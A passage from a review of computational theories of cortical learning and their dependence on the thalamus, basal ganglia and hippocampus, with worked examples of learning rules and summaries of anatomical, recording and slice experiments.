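How neurons might do this remains open. Granier and Senn derive simpler rules that use quantities closer to the synapse, and they suggest that separate dendritic compartments could calculate them, as in Sacramento's model. They do not claim that the brain is a transformer. Their proposal fits reports that single cells in the higher-order thalamus combine signals from different cortical areas, and that layer 5 cells tend not to drive the nuclei that project back to their own area. The proposal would lose much of its support if most of these thalamic cells turned out to respond to only one cortical area, or if activity in the upper layers did not multiply the output of layer 5.

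### Whether only one account is sufficient

O'Reilly makes a stronger claim than the other theorists. He argues that a sufficient account of cortical learning must approximate a general algorithm powerful enough for human-level intelligence, run on known circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He concludes that only the temporal-derivative theory meets all three conditions, a conclusion he calls deliberately provocative.

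O'Reilly holds that only backpropagation meets the first condition, since almost every powerful neural network depends on it. He dismisses Hebbian learning on the grounds that there is no reason to think it can train a network with many layers. The success of backpropagation is good evidence that it can produce intelligent behaviour, but it does not show that the cortex uses it. Hawkins and colleagues deny that the cortex has the problem that backpropagation solves, because in their theory each column learns whole objects and needs no deep hierarchy. The division between backpropagation and Hebbian learning is also incomplete, since the 2020 model by O'Reilly and colleagues included a Hebbian term and learned nothing without it.

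On the second condition, O'Reilly's objections count most heavily against predictive coding, which has separate error cells and sends only errors upward. Higher visual areas clearly represent what is in the scene, and predictive coding has to explain how they do so when they receive only errors from below. The objections largely don't apply to the dendritic theory, because its pyramidal cells send ordinary activity to one another and keep the error in a separate part of the cell. Its learning rule has the same form as O'Reilly's, except that the two values are separated by position in the cell instead of by time. Each theory still depends on an unproven property of a known circuit. The dendritic theory needs inhibitory cells that learn to cancel feedback very precisely, and O'Reilly's needs layer 6 to drive the pulvinar.

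The third condition favours O'Reilly, who has a specific chemical mechanism and an experiment that supports it. Granier and Senn leave the synaptic mechanism open, and Mumford offers no learning rule. But O'Reilly also describes a second, faster kind of learning in the layer 5 output cells, in which strong input to the apical dendrites marks synapses for change over several seconds. It is still unclear what provides the target for this learning, though O'Reilly suggests a thalamic nucleus controlled by the basal ganglia. So even on his account, the temporal-derivative rule may be only part of how the cortex learns, and he says that much more experimental work is needed to decide between the alternatives.

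The thalamic theories differ in the functions they assign to much the same connections from layers 5 and 6, so anatomy alone cannot distinguish them, but recordings from the higher-order thalamus could help. If O'Reilly is right, its cells should represent the coming input before the layer 5 burst arrives. On Mumford's theory, a degraded pattern should become cleaner after it reaches the thalamus. Hawkins and colleagues would expect the responses to depend on the orientation of one object relative to another, and Granier and Senn would expect them to match a weighted sum of the outputs of several cortical areas.

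## Theories that divide learning among cortex, basal ganglia and hippocampus

The theories of cortex and thalamus place most learning in cortical connections and differ over where the error signal comes from. Other theories assign different kinds of learning to different structures. An animal has to find regularities in what it senses, discover which actions bring reward, and remember events that happened only once. A learning rule that suits one of these tasks may suit the others badly. Under these theories, whether cortical learning can be studied in isolation depends on what has to pass between the structures.

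### Structures sorted by how they learn

A popular division of this kind goes back to *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (Doya, 1999). Researchers had long associated the cerebellum and the basal ganglia with movement, but evidence had accumulated that both take part in other tasks. Doya proposed distinguishing the three structures by how they learn rather than by what they are for. Learning algorithms differ in the teaching signal they receive, and Doya matched one kind of signal to each structure.

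In supervised learning, the learner receives the size and direction of the error in each of its outputs. A standard rule for this case is the delta rule,

Δ*w* = ε · (*t* − *y*) · *x*

where *t* is the correct output, *y* the actual output, *x* the input and ε the learning rate. Doya assigned this kind of learning to the cerebellum. Each of its Purkinje cells has about 200,000 inputs that carry information about the senses and movement commands, plus a single climbing fibre. The climbing fibre fires only a few times a second and signals errors, such as the slip of an image across the retina. Ordinary inputs that are active at the same moment as the climbing fibre become weaker.

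In reinforcement learning, the teaching signal is a single number that reflects how good the outcome was but not what the right action would have been. Doya assigned reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia, where dopamine could carry this number.

In this proposal, the cortex learns without supervision, meaning without a teaching signal from outside. Doya's example is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active cells, using almost the same rule as predictive coding. Unsupervised learning in this sense can still use errors, as long as they arise inside the cortex.

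Doya's evidence is weaker for the cortex than for the other two structures. Early visual experience shapes what cortical cells respond to, and cortical connections strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. Both findings fit unsupervised learning, but they would also fit O'Reilly's rule, in which an outcome arriving through the thalamus drives the cells.

### The reward prediction error

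Reinforcement learning usually starts from the value of a situation, *V*(*s*), which is the total reward the learner expects from that point on. After each step, the learner compares this estimate with what it has just found out:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a rat stands at a lever and expects a reward of 0.4. It presses, receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends, so *V*(*s*′) = 0. The reward prediction error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of standing at the lever rises from 0.4 to 0.46. If no reward had come, δ would have been −0.4 and the value would have fallen to 0.36.

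The same equation lets a reward change the values of events that came well before it. Suppose a light comes on before the lever appears, and the light's value is still 0. With γ = 0.9, when the lever appears, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.46 − 0 = 0.414, even though the rat has not received a reward. Over many trials, the light gains value too. Dopamine cells likewise fire at a cue that predicts a reward.

In Doya's account, one compartment of the striatum learns values and another learns actions. A connection onto an action cell changes in proportion to δ, its input and how far the cell's activity departed from its usual level. If the cell was more active than usual and the outcome was better than expected (positive δ), the connections from its active inputs strengthen. This trial-and-error credit assignment works with a single δ for the whole structure, but it is slow when many cells vary at once, because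 each cell's contribution is hard to separate from the others'.

The basal ganglia can learn efficiently in this way only if their input describes the situation well, and in Doya's scheme the cortex provides that description. The cortex also links the basal ganglia to the cerebellum, since Doya thought the two had no direct connections. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews evidence that pathways below the cortex do connect them. These pathways count against the idea that the two interact only through the cortex, but they do not show that the structures learn by the same method. Since proposing this scheme, Doya has also co-authored *Consensus Paper*, with Caligiore, Pezzulo and colleagues, on the interplay of the cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex.

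A harder problem for Doya's division is that cortical activity reflects the task at hand, including the links between sensations and actions that lead to reward (Wang and Halassa, 2021, *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems*). An unsupervised learner should represent whatever is common in its input, useful or not. Dopamine also reaches the cortex, but Wang and Halassa doubt that it could directly train such links there. In the striatum, a transporter protein clears dopamine quickly, so the signal applies to the action just taken and not the next one. The cortex has little of this protein, and dopamine levels there may change too slowly to single out an action.

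One solution is that the basal ganglia influence which cortical cells are active during behaviour, and an ordinary Hebbian rule then strengthens the connections between those cells. In the notation used earlier, the rule is still Δ*w* = F(*x*, *y*), with no added term for reward, but the basal ganglia have helped to determine *y*. A researcher who measured only the cortical synapse would find a complete, unsupervised rule and could miss why it produces useful learning.

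### Gates on prefrontal memory

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps to hold information in mind for a task. This working memory must keep its contents while irrelevant things happen, but replace them quickly when something relevant arrives. It could not do both with input connections of fixed strength, because strong connections would let distractions in and weak ones would keep relevant information out.

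In *Making working memory work*, O'Reilly and Frank (2006) propose that the basal ganglia control when prefrontal working memory changes. Prefrontal cells keep a pattern active by themselves until the direct pathway disinhibits part of the thalamus, which lets the corresponding patch of prefrontal cortex take in new content. The basal ganglia gate each patch separately, so one item can change while another remains.

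Suppose someone hears a digit, then several letters, and must name the digit when a tone sounds. The gate should open for the digit and stay shut for the letters, but at first nothing marks the digit as worth keeping. On some trials the gate happens to open at the right time, the answer is correct and δ is positive. Dopamine then strengthens the striatal connections that opened the gate. O'Reilly and Frank wanted to explain executive control without a homunculus, an inner controller whose own decisions would need explaining, so the controller in their model is a set of gates that learns from reward.

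According to LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, each part of this design has a specialized job, and the system becomes capable only when the parts interact after enough learning. If the gates opened at random, the prefrontal cortex could still change its connections, but on many trials the digit would be gone when the tone sounded, and no cortical rule could then learn how the two are related. The basal ganglia learn to control what information the cortex can learn from.

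Software needs gates and a way to train them, but it can leave out the anatomy of the basal ganglia. Long short-term memory networks, a standard machine-learning method for sequences, contain learned gates within a single network. Backpropagation trains these gates together with the rest of the network, whereas the gates in the brain model need their own teaching signal and learning rule.

### Thalamic control over which associations change

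Wang and Halassa extend gating from the contents of memory to learning. Their example is a pedestrian from the United States who has learned to look left before crossing the road. In Britain, the same person must learn to look right without losing the old habit, which will be needed again at home. The brain therefore has to credit each action in the correct context. In their notation, it must learn *a* = *f*_c(*s*), where the action *a* depends on the situation *s* through a mapping that differs with the context *c*.

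They propose that the thalamus represents the context. Each set of thalamic cells amplifies the connections within one cortical subnetwork, so that subnetwork dominates the response. Because Hebbian learning requires activity, the amplified connections also change the most. When a different set of thalamic cells amplifies another subnetwork, what the first subnetwork learned stays largely intact. The thalamus thus determines which associations the cortex can use and revise.

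In Wang and Halassa's theory, the basal ganglia learn from reward which thalamic cells to select. Their selections then train two other sets of connections. Those from cortex to thalamus quickly learn to activate the right thalamic pattern in each context, while those within the cortex slowly learn to represent what many contexts have in common. In both cases, a direct connection strengthens when it is active together with the pathway from the basal ganglia, while that pathway weakens, so control gradually passes from the basal ganglia to the direct connections. The theory is based partly on songbirds, in which a circuit through the basal ganglia is necessary for learning a song but much less so for singing it later.

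The thalamus also helps with delayed rewards by controlling how long a cortical memory lasts. In their simplified model of the prefrontal cortex, a trace fades with the time constant

τ_eff = τ / (1 − (1 + *m*) · *w* · *g*)

where τ is the time constant of a cell alone, *m* is the thalamic input, *w* is the strength with which cortical cells excite one another, and *g* is how steeply they respond to input. Let *w* = 2 and *g* = 0.25. With no thalamic input, the trace lasts 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as long as it would in a single cell. With *m* = 0.8, it lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as long. A moderate change in thalamic input can therefore keep a cue active until the reward arrives, without any change in the cortical connections.

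The thalamus does more here than supply input. A switch could replace it if a programmer labelled each context, but an animal has to infer the context from its recent history, and the connections that infer it must learn. The thalamus and basal ganglia therefore carry out a step of the algorithm with rules of their own. Without that step, the cortex would still learn the British habit, but at the expense of the American one. An experimenter could test this by silencing the relevant thalamic cells only while an animal learns a second context, then checking whether what it learned in the first has suffered.

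Wang and Halassa give equations for several parts of the system but do not simulate the whole. In their proposal, separate subnetworks protect old knowledge, but the cortex has a limited number of cells to divide among them. They answer that the basal ganglia can select the same subnetwork for tasks that share a principle, such as anticipating an opponent in chess and in Go. However, a new task can overwrite the connections it shares with older tasks, so those connections still need some other protection.

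### A slow learner and a fast one

In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus provides that protection. The theory starts from evidence that amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampal system can erase recent memories while sparing old ones. In some severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) asked whether it is an accident that memories take so long to become independent of the hippocampus. They concluded that the cortex has to learn slowly to extract general knowledge.

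*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updates the theory and gives two reasons for changing connections in small steps. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, and small changes let the network average over many samples, while a large change would make it follow the most recent one. Second, the best change for one connection depends on all the others, so the signals that guide each change are weak and noisy early in learning.

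Slow learning is a problem when an animal has only one chance to learn something. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole should not need ten more encounters to learn to avoid the place. But if a network makes large changes to store information about the lion at once, it can damage its stored information about other animals. This damage, called catastrophic interference, occurs because the cortex uses overlapping representations, in which similar things activate many of the same cells.

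#### How new learning overwrites old

A network with three inputs and one output can show the effect. Its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and it has learned to output 1 for input A, which is (1, 1, 0), since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Now it has to learn to output 0 for input B, which is (0, 1, 1). Its current output for B is 0.5, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule lowers the weight of each active input by 0.25. The weights become (0.5, 0.25, −0.25), and the output for B is now 0. But the output for A has fallen to 0.75, although the correct output is still 1.

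The damage comes from the middle input, which A and B share. In general, one training step on B changes the answer to A by

ε × (error on B) × (overlap between A and B)

which here is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.25. Without overlap there would be no damage, but there would also be no generalization, because overlap is what lets knowledge about one thing carry over to a similar one.

A lower learning rate does not solve the problem by itself. At a rate of 0.05, the first step on B costs A only 0.025, but it also moves the answer to B only from 0.5 to 0.45. If the network goes on practising B alone until it gets B right, it ends up at the same weights as before, and A again falls to 0.75. What rescues A is returning to it between steps on B. At the original rate of 0.5, alternating the two inputs gives:

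| Trained on | Weights afterwards | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (0.625, 0.375, −0.25) | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | (0.625, 0.3125, −0.3125) | 0.9375 | 0 |
| A | (0.65625, 0.34375, −0.3125) | 1 | 0.03125 |

Each round cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size, and the weights approach (⅔, ⅓, −⅓), which give the correct output for both inputs. Practice on B alone never leads to such weights.

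#### Replay from the hippocampus

Interleaving requires old examples to recur, but everyday experience does not repeat them in a convenient order. In the theory, the hippocampus stores each event quickly and later replays it to the cortex, mixed with other memories and new experience. Each replay changes cortical connections slightly.

The hippocampus can learn fast because it keeps memories apart. The dentate gyrus gives even similar events distinct patterns of activity in CA3, a process called pattern separation. In *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, O'Reilly and Norman attribute this to the sparse firing of the dentate gyrus. If two unrelated events each activate a random 500 of 1,000 cells, they will share about 250. If each activates only 20, they will share fewer than one on average. By the formula above, an overlap near zero means almost no interference, even with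 a high learning rate. Strengthened connections among the CA3 cells then allow part of a pattern, such as the sight of the watering hole, to bring back the rest.

This system could not replace the cortex, because its capacity is limited and, by storing similar events separately, it discards most of what they have in common. It is good at storing events and replaying them. Recordings in rodents suggest that replay during rest runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so the system can replay one event many times in a single sleep.

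Kumaran and colleagues qualify the original theory by accepting that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. The small network behaves similarly. If the correct answer to B had been 0.4 instead of 0, the error would have been only −0.1, and learning B in one step would have worsened the answer to A by just 0.05. Slow learning is therefore less a fixed property of cortical tissue than a way to protect earlier learning when overlapping inputs produce large errors.

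They also argue that replay does more than mix examples. Replay favours rewarding events, and they suggest that it gives unusual but important experiences more weight than their frequency would justify. It can also join pieces of different routes into a path that the animal has never taken. A buffer that stores examples and returns them in shuffled order, like the one used in artificial networks that learned to play Atari games, could reproduce the mixing. But choosing what to repeat is a teaching role, and constructing new examples is closer to computing. It is also unclear which old memories the brain mixes in. The cortex may generate suitable patterns from its own knowledge, which would make it less dependent on the hippocampus for old material, though not for the new event.

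### Simple interfaces or a dependent cortex

A division of labour would help anyone who wants to study the cortex alone, because modules with different jobs may need to exchange very little. In Doya's scheme, the cortex passes on a description of the situation, the basal ganglia work with a single number, and the cortical learning rule needs nothing back from them. A cortex that had never had basal ganglia should therefore still form good representations, even if the animal could not learn what to do with them.

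According to the theory of complementary learning systems, a cortex without a hippocampus should still learn material it encounters often enough and in mixed order. If hippocampal replay only mixes examples, then training that interleaves old and new material should substitute for it in an animal with hippocampal damage. If the animal still loses old knowledge under such training, the hippocampus must contribute something else.

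The frontal cortex seems to depend more on the basal ganglia than the sensory cortex does. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, basal ganglia output sent through the thalamus may both gate frontal activity and train cortical connections in detail, through the same kind of predictive signal that O'Reilly assigns to the thalamus. If so, the frontal cortex lacks the right kind of teaching signal until the basal ganglia have learned something. A theory of cortical learning that omits the basal ganglia could then be complete for sensory cortex but not for frontal cortex.

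Even when the cortex and striatum exchange few signals, their learning can depend on each other's timing. The striatum learns values for patterns of cortical activity. If the cortex later represents the same situation with a different pattern, those values no longer apply. The cortex must therefore change slowly compared with the striatum, or the striatum must keep relearning. Doya also leaves open what sets the learning rates and what assembles the right modules for a new task. The learning rates may be set by cell groups deep in the brain whose chemical messengers, including acetylcholine and noradrenaline, regulate plasticity in the cortex. If so, even an unsupervised cortex would not set its own learning rate.

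The theories also differ over how long the cortex depends on the basal ganglia. *Open and closed loops* (Trapp, Schroll and Hamker, 2012) proposes, as Wang and Halassa do, that the basal ganglia guide the growth of connections between cortex and thalamus, which may then take over. If the basal ganglia mainly guide learning, damage to them should impair new learning but spare well-practised behaviour. Gating theory implies that they are needed every time someone performs a task that keeps updating working memory, so damage should also disrupt well-practised tasks of this kind.

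## What wiring and recordings show

A loop can train the cortex or compute for it only if the necessary connections exist. If the basal ganglia train the frontal cortex, for instance, their output must reach the cortical cells being trained. Anatomists look for such connections by injecting tracers, which are dyes or modified viruses that travel along axons and show where they lead. Recordings from animals that are learning show when activity changes and whether the change depends on reward. Both methods can rule out a theory more easily than they can confirm one, because neither removes or replaces the signal that the theory says the cortex receives.

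### Outputs from every cortical area

According to Sherman, layer 5 cells project below the cortex from every area that anatomists have examined for such outputs. These areas include the primary visual cortex, which most researchers regard as purely sensory. Most or all layer 5 axons that reach the thalamus, whatever area they come from, also branch to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head. *Single-axon level morphological analysis of corticofugal projection neurons in mouse barrel field* reports that layer 5 cells in the whisker area of the mouse cortex also reach the striatum and the pons.

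Sherman explains this pattern by evolution. The cortex evolved without motor circuits of its own, and it can move the body only through older centres in the brainstem and spinal cord, apart from a few direct connections to motor neurons in some primates. If this explanation is right, every area would need a layer 5 output even if all learning took place in the cortex, so the outputs show only that other structures could take part in its learning.

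The return path through the higher-order thalamus is more informative. In mice, researchers have traced routes for vision, hearing and touch that run from layer 5 of a primary area through the thalamus to a secondary area. Another such route runs from the touch cortex to the motor cortex. On all these forward routes, the thalamic axons act as drivers on the cortical cells they reach. On the feedback routes found so far, which lead to the primary visual and touch areas, they act only as modulators.

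This difference fits O'Reilly's theory fairly well. The outcome that trains the secondary visual cortex would arrive by a strong forward route, while primary areas, which O'Reilly and colleagues expect the pulvinar to help only indirectly, receive the weaker kind of input. But Sherman stresses that the examples are few, and a strong connection could carry many signals other than an outcome.

### Why a small share of synapses can matter

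Some researchers use the number of connections to argue that the cortex is largely self-contained. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* treats the brain as a set of modules that exchange much more information internally than with one another, and uses the number of connections as a proxy for the amount of information. The cortex has far more connections within itself than with other structures, and axons from the thalamus form only a small share of its synapses. By this measure, the thalamus should matter little to what the cortex computes.

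The thalamus shows why an input's share of synapses is an unreliable measure of its influence. Driver inputs form about 7% of the synapses in first-order nuclei and only about 2% in higher-order ones, yet they supply the information that the nucleus passes on.

Driver synapses make up for their small number by releasing neurotransmitter more reliably than modulators, producing a larger first response and usually lying closer to the cell body. Sherman's laboratory has classified inputs to 639 cells in slices of mouse brain, 545 of them cortical, and found that drivers and modulators form two distinct groups in the cortex as well as in the thalamus.

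Suppose a cortical cell has 100 active inputs, 5 of them from the thalamus, and each thalamic input is ten times as strong as each of the others. The thalamus then provides 50 of 145 units of excitation, about a third, through 5% of the synapses. Timing can also increase its effect. The synapses from the visual thalamus to the cortex weaken when signals follow one another within about a tenth of a second and recover during a pause, so a burst after a silence has an especially large effect.

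The thalamus can therefore strongly influence cortical activity despite its few synapses. But this strength alone does not indicate that the thalamus computes, because a structure that only supplied the cortex with input would also need strong synapses.

### Channels through the basal ganglia

Foster and colleagues made about 700 tracer injections in 268 male mice to count the channels that lead from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. Earlier work had divided the main part of the striatum into 29 domains, each with its own combination of cortical inputs. The team traced the output of these domains and found 36 domains in the external globus pallidus, on the indirect pathway, and 14 in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, one of the output nuclei. Two thalamic nuclei that receive dense input from the substantia nigra, the parafascicular and the ventromedial, each contained six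 domains.

The direct pathway mixes its inputs more than the indirect one. A small patch of the substantia nigra received axons from 6.5 striatal domains on average, compared with 3.75 for a patch of the external globus pallidus. To test whether the overlapping axons share target cells, researchers stimulated axons from one striatal domain while recording from cells that receive input from another. All six cells in the substantia nigra responded, but only one of six in the globus pallidus did.

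The team also tested whether the loop closes. In two mice, they made the axons from the mouth region of the parafascicular nucleus sensitive to light, and labelled the motor cortex cells that project to the mouth region of the striatum. When they shone light on slices of this cortex, 9 of 13 labelled cells responded with excitation. So the cortical cells that send signals into the loop receive direct input from the thalamic cells at its end. The team used the same method to demonstrate the loop in a second channel, which serves associative functions.

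Theories like Wang and Halassa's need the basal ganglia to influence the same cortical cells whose activity they have just evaluated, and a closed loop makes this possible. The returning signal also seems coarser than the outgoing one, since 29 striatal domains feed six thalamic ones. A coarse signal would be better suited to selecting or gating a patch of cortex than to correcting individual connections. But each domain contains many cells and could carry many different signals. The number of domains also depends partly on the analysis. In the front half of the substantia nigra, the data supported either six or ten domains, and Foster and colleagues chose ten because they wanted the finest coherent division. They did not analyse the internal globus pallidus, which is another output nucleus, or several other parts of the thalamus.

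Some loops are open, meaning that the signal ends up in a different cortical area from the one that sent it. *An open cortico-basal ganglia loop allows limbic control over motor output* describes a route in rats by which cortical areas involved in motivation influence the motor cortex through the basal ganglia. It is also uncertain how far closed loops extend beyond the frontal lobe. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate*, an earlier review, found only one study that had traced a complete loop for a visual area, and left open whether every area that projects to the basal ganglia gets a return signal.

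The thalamic and basal ganglia loops are also hard to separate from each other. *Thalamic Interactions With the Basal Ganglia* describes extensive projections from the thalamus to the striatum as well as to the cortex. An experimenter who silences part of the thalamus may therefore also remove an input to the striatum, and could mistake the effect of one loop for that of the other.

### The shallow brain hypothesis

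Every cortical area, high or low in the hierarchy, exchanges signals directly with structures below the cortex. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) conclude from this, in *How deep is the brain?*, that the hierarchy works together with a massively parallel process to which these structures contribute substantially. Deep learning networks process information through a long stack of layers, and most predictive coding models likewise assume that signals pass up and down a hierarchy of cortical areas. The paper argues that models without the parallel process probably lack essential principles of brain computation.

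The shallow brain hypothesis gets its name from the idea that a signal from any cortical area can reach a subcortical structure in very few steps. For example, a bright flash could trigger an eye movement through the primary visual cortex and the superior colliculus before higher visual areas have finished processing it. According to the University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023), fast shallow computations can run at the same time as slow deep ones, providing shortcuts to decisions that would otherwise take too long.

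The anatomical premise has good support, at least for the outputs of layer 5, but the conclusion needs more than anatomy. A direct output from a cortical area may simply carry out a decision the cortex has already made, and a direct input may supply information or adjust the cells' responsiveness. To show that a subcortical structure takes part in the computation, an experimenter would have to establish how it transforms its inputs and that the result of the computation depends on that transformation.

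The same caution applies to the opposing hierarchical view, because both views infer how the brain computes from how it is connected. Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* that anatomists inferred the cortical hierarchy largely from the layers in which axons between areas end. Lee and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers who proposed the hypothesis, say that neither experiments nor computer models have yet proved that fast functions rely mainly on the short routes. They offer their own network as a first step.

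The cortical algorithm could still be studied without the short routes if they only speed up decisions, but leaving them out would change the algorithm if the cortex adjusts its connections according to what comes back along them. The existence of the routes is compatible with either possibility. *Imagination vs. routines*, an article that applies the hypothesis to culture, lists fast learning through direct loops among the benefits that Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru propose.

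### Which changes first, striatum or prefrontal cortex

Recordings made during learning can show whether activity changes first in the striatum or the prefrontal cortex. It should change first in the striatum if the basal ganglia learn an association from reward and then train the frontal cortex, and in the prefrontal cortex if that area works out what to do and the basal ganglia later turn it into a habit.

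*Different time courses of learning-related activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum* (Pasupathy and Miller, 2005) compared the two structures by recording from both at once in monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of two pictures for half a second, waited for a second and then looked left or right. It got juice if it looked in the direction paired with the picture. The pictures were new each day, so the monkey had to learn the pairings by trial and error. Once it had mastered them, the experimenters swapped the pairings without warning, usually several times in a session. After a swap, the monkeys at first made almost no correct choices, quickly rose to chance and then improved slowly.

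Over 51 sessions, Pasupathy and Miller recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum. In both areas, over a third of the cells responded differently depending on the direction of the eye movement. As the monkeys learned, this difference moved earlier in the trial, from the end of the delay towards the time when the picture was on the screen. To track this shift, they calculated the "rise time", the moment when the difference reached half its maximum, for each successive correct trial.

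| | Caudate nucleus | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 279 | 432 |
| Neurons that distinguished the directions | 101 (36%) | 168 (39%) |
| Correct trial at which rise time changed fastest | 4 | 7 |
| Greatest change in rise time per trial | 480 ms | 108 ms |
| Correct trial at which rise time levelled off | 6 | 12 |
| Correlation of rise time with share of correct choices | −0.79 | −0.96 |

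Activity changed earlier and more abruptly in the caudate than in the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys needed about 20 correct trials per picture to reach 95% of their total improvement, and their choices followed the slower prefrontal change more closely.

This order fits the idea that dopamine quickly trains the striatum, whose output then trains slower Hebbian learning in the cortex. Pasupathy and Miller suggest this, but they also suggest that the two structures may belong to separate learning systems that compete in this task, with the caudate forming rapid habits and the prefrontal cortex allowing flexible reversals. In that case, the caudate could change first without training the cortex.

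The striatum could change earlier than the cortex even if the cortex drives it. Suppose a cortical signal grows in equal steps over 12 trials, so it reaches half its final size on trial 6. If striatal cells switch fully on once the cortical signal reaches a quarter of its final size, they switch on at trial 3. The striatum would then appear to lead by three trials, although it only responds to the cortex. This is a real possibility because Pasupathy and Miller describe the striatal changes as almost bistable, meaning close to a switch between two states.

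The order can also reverse. *Time encoding migrates from prefrontal cortex to dorsal striatum during learning* reports that in rats learning to time their responses, the prefrontal cortex carried more information about time early in learning and the striatum carried more later. Drugs that shut down the prefrontal cortex impaired learning but not performance of the learned task, whereas shutting down the striatum after learning did impair performance. The species, task and recording sites differ from those in the monkey experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the rat result rules out a general rule that the striatum learns first.

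Other structures may also contribute to reversals. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that in macaques, the frontal cortex and thalamus carried information about choices and about switches in the task's hidden state around the time of each choice, while the hippocampus continually tracked how likely a reversal was. Disrupting each of the three with ultrasound impaired the animals in a different way. Recording from two structures can show which changes first, but it can miss a third that drives both.

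### Visual learning without reward

Recordings have also helped to answer whether learning in sensory cortex needs reward at all. Many experiments have found that cells in the visual cortex become better at distinguishing two images when an animal learns to respond to one of them. Researchers usually attributed this change to the task. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also happens without a task.

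Their mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls had natural textures, such as leaves or circles. One group received water in one of two corridors, and after about two weeks these mice licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never received water there. A third saw only striped walls, as a control for the effects of running in virtual reality. The team made 89 recordings in 19 mice, each of about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons across the visual cortex. They counted a neuron as selective if its responses to the two corridors differed enough relative to their variability from trial to trial.

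In the medial part of the higher visual cortex, the number of selective neurons rose by a similar amount with and without reward, but did not rise in the mice that saw stripes. When the team later introduced a second leaf texture without reward, the trained mice licked in response to it at first, then learned to stop. Neural responses to the two leaf textures became more distinct both in these mice and in the unrewarded group, which had no reason to tell them apart. The clearest difference between the trained and unrewarded mice was in the anterior visual areas, where a group of neurons became active as the trained mice approached an expected reward and fell silent when it came. The unrewarded mice lacked this signal.

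The changes also seemed useful. In a separate behavioural experiment, 11 mice ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward before the team trained them on the task. They could tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water. The 5 mice without such experience and the 7 that had seen striped corridors could not do so that day, although all three groups performed well by the fifth day of training. Since the striped corridors gave no advantage, the benefit came from experience with the textures and not just from being used to the apparatus.

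These findings support Doya's proposal that the cortex learns without supervision, and they count against any theory in which sensory cortex needs a reward signal from the basal ganglia to form useful representations. Reward may still improve these representations. The number of selective neurons in primary visual cortex changed little in Zhong and colleagues' mice, but Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) found that associating a stimulus with reward strengthened its representation there, in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*.

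The unrewarded mice had an intact thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus, so their learning does not show that the cortex can learn without these structures. O'Reilly's theory also predicts that mice should learn from unrewarded experience, because it holds that the cortex learns from the next sensory input, which reaches it through the pulvinar, part of the thalamus. The hippocampus could have replayed the corridors to the cortex between sessions. Dopamine may also have played a part, since new surroundings can be rewarding in themselves. The team recorded only from cortical neurons, so it could not rule this out.

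## What cortical tissue learns in a dish

Taking a piece of cortex out of the brain cuts all three loops. If the piece can still learn, at least part of the learning algorithm runs on cortical connections alone. Researchers have tested this with slices of cortex, which keep much of their original layering and local wiring, and with cultures of separated cells, which grow new connections on a flat surface. They have also used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

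### Slices that learn an interval

Liu and Buonomano (2025), in *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, asked whether a patch of cortex can learn by itself when one event will follow another. They cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the hearing and touch areas of mice five to seven days old, and kept the slices alive for three to four weeks. They used viruses to give some pyramidal cells a protein that makes them fire under red light, and others a protein that does the same under blue light. Roughly 10–15% of the neurons carried one of the proteins, and none detectably carried both.

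Pulses of red and blue light then replaced sensory input. The red pulses lasted 440 milliseconds and the blue pulses 80. The blue light began 10 milliseconds after the red began in one group of slices, and 370 milliseconds after in the other. The pair was repeated every 20 seconds for about 24 hours, or about 4,300 times. The procedure copies classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone precedes a puff of air.

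After training, Liu and Buonomano shone red light alone on the slices and recorded from individual cells. They also recorded the bouts of activity that slices produce without any stimulus.

| | 10 ms gap | 370 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cells tested with red light alone | 30 | 35 |
| Peak response after red light began | 203 ms | 648 ms |
| Middle of the evoked synaptic activity | 150 ms | 479 ms |
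| Cells recorded without stimulation | 24 | 21 |
| Peak of a spontaneous bout after it began | 54 ms | 462 ms |

Both groups received the same red light in the test, so the difference must come from their training. The match with the trained interval is only approximate. In the 370 ms group, activity began to rise at about the time the blue light was due but peaked well after it would have ended. The slices had clearly learned when activity should rise, but there is less evidence that they had learned which cells should be active, because cells that responded to blue light followed the same time course as unlabelled cells.

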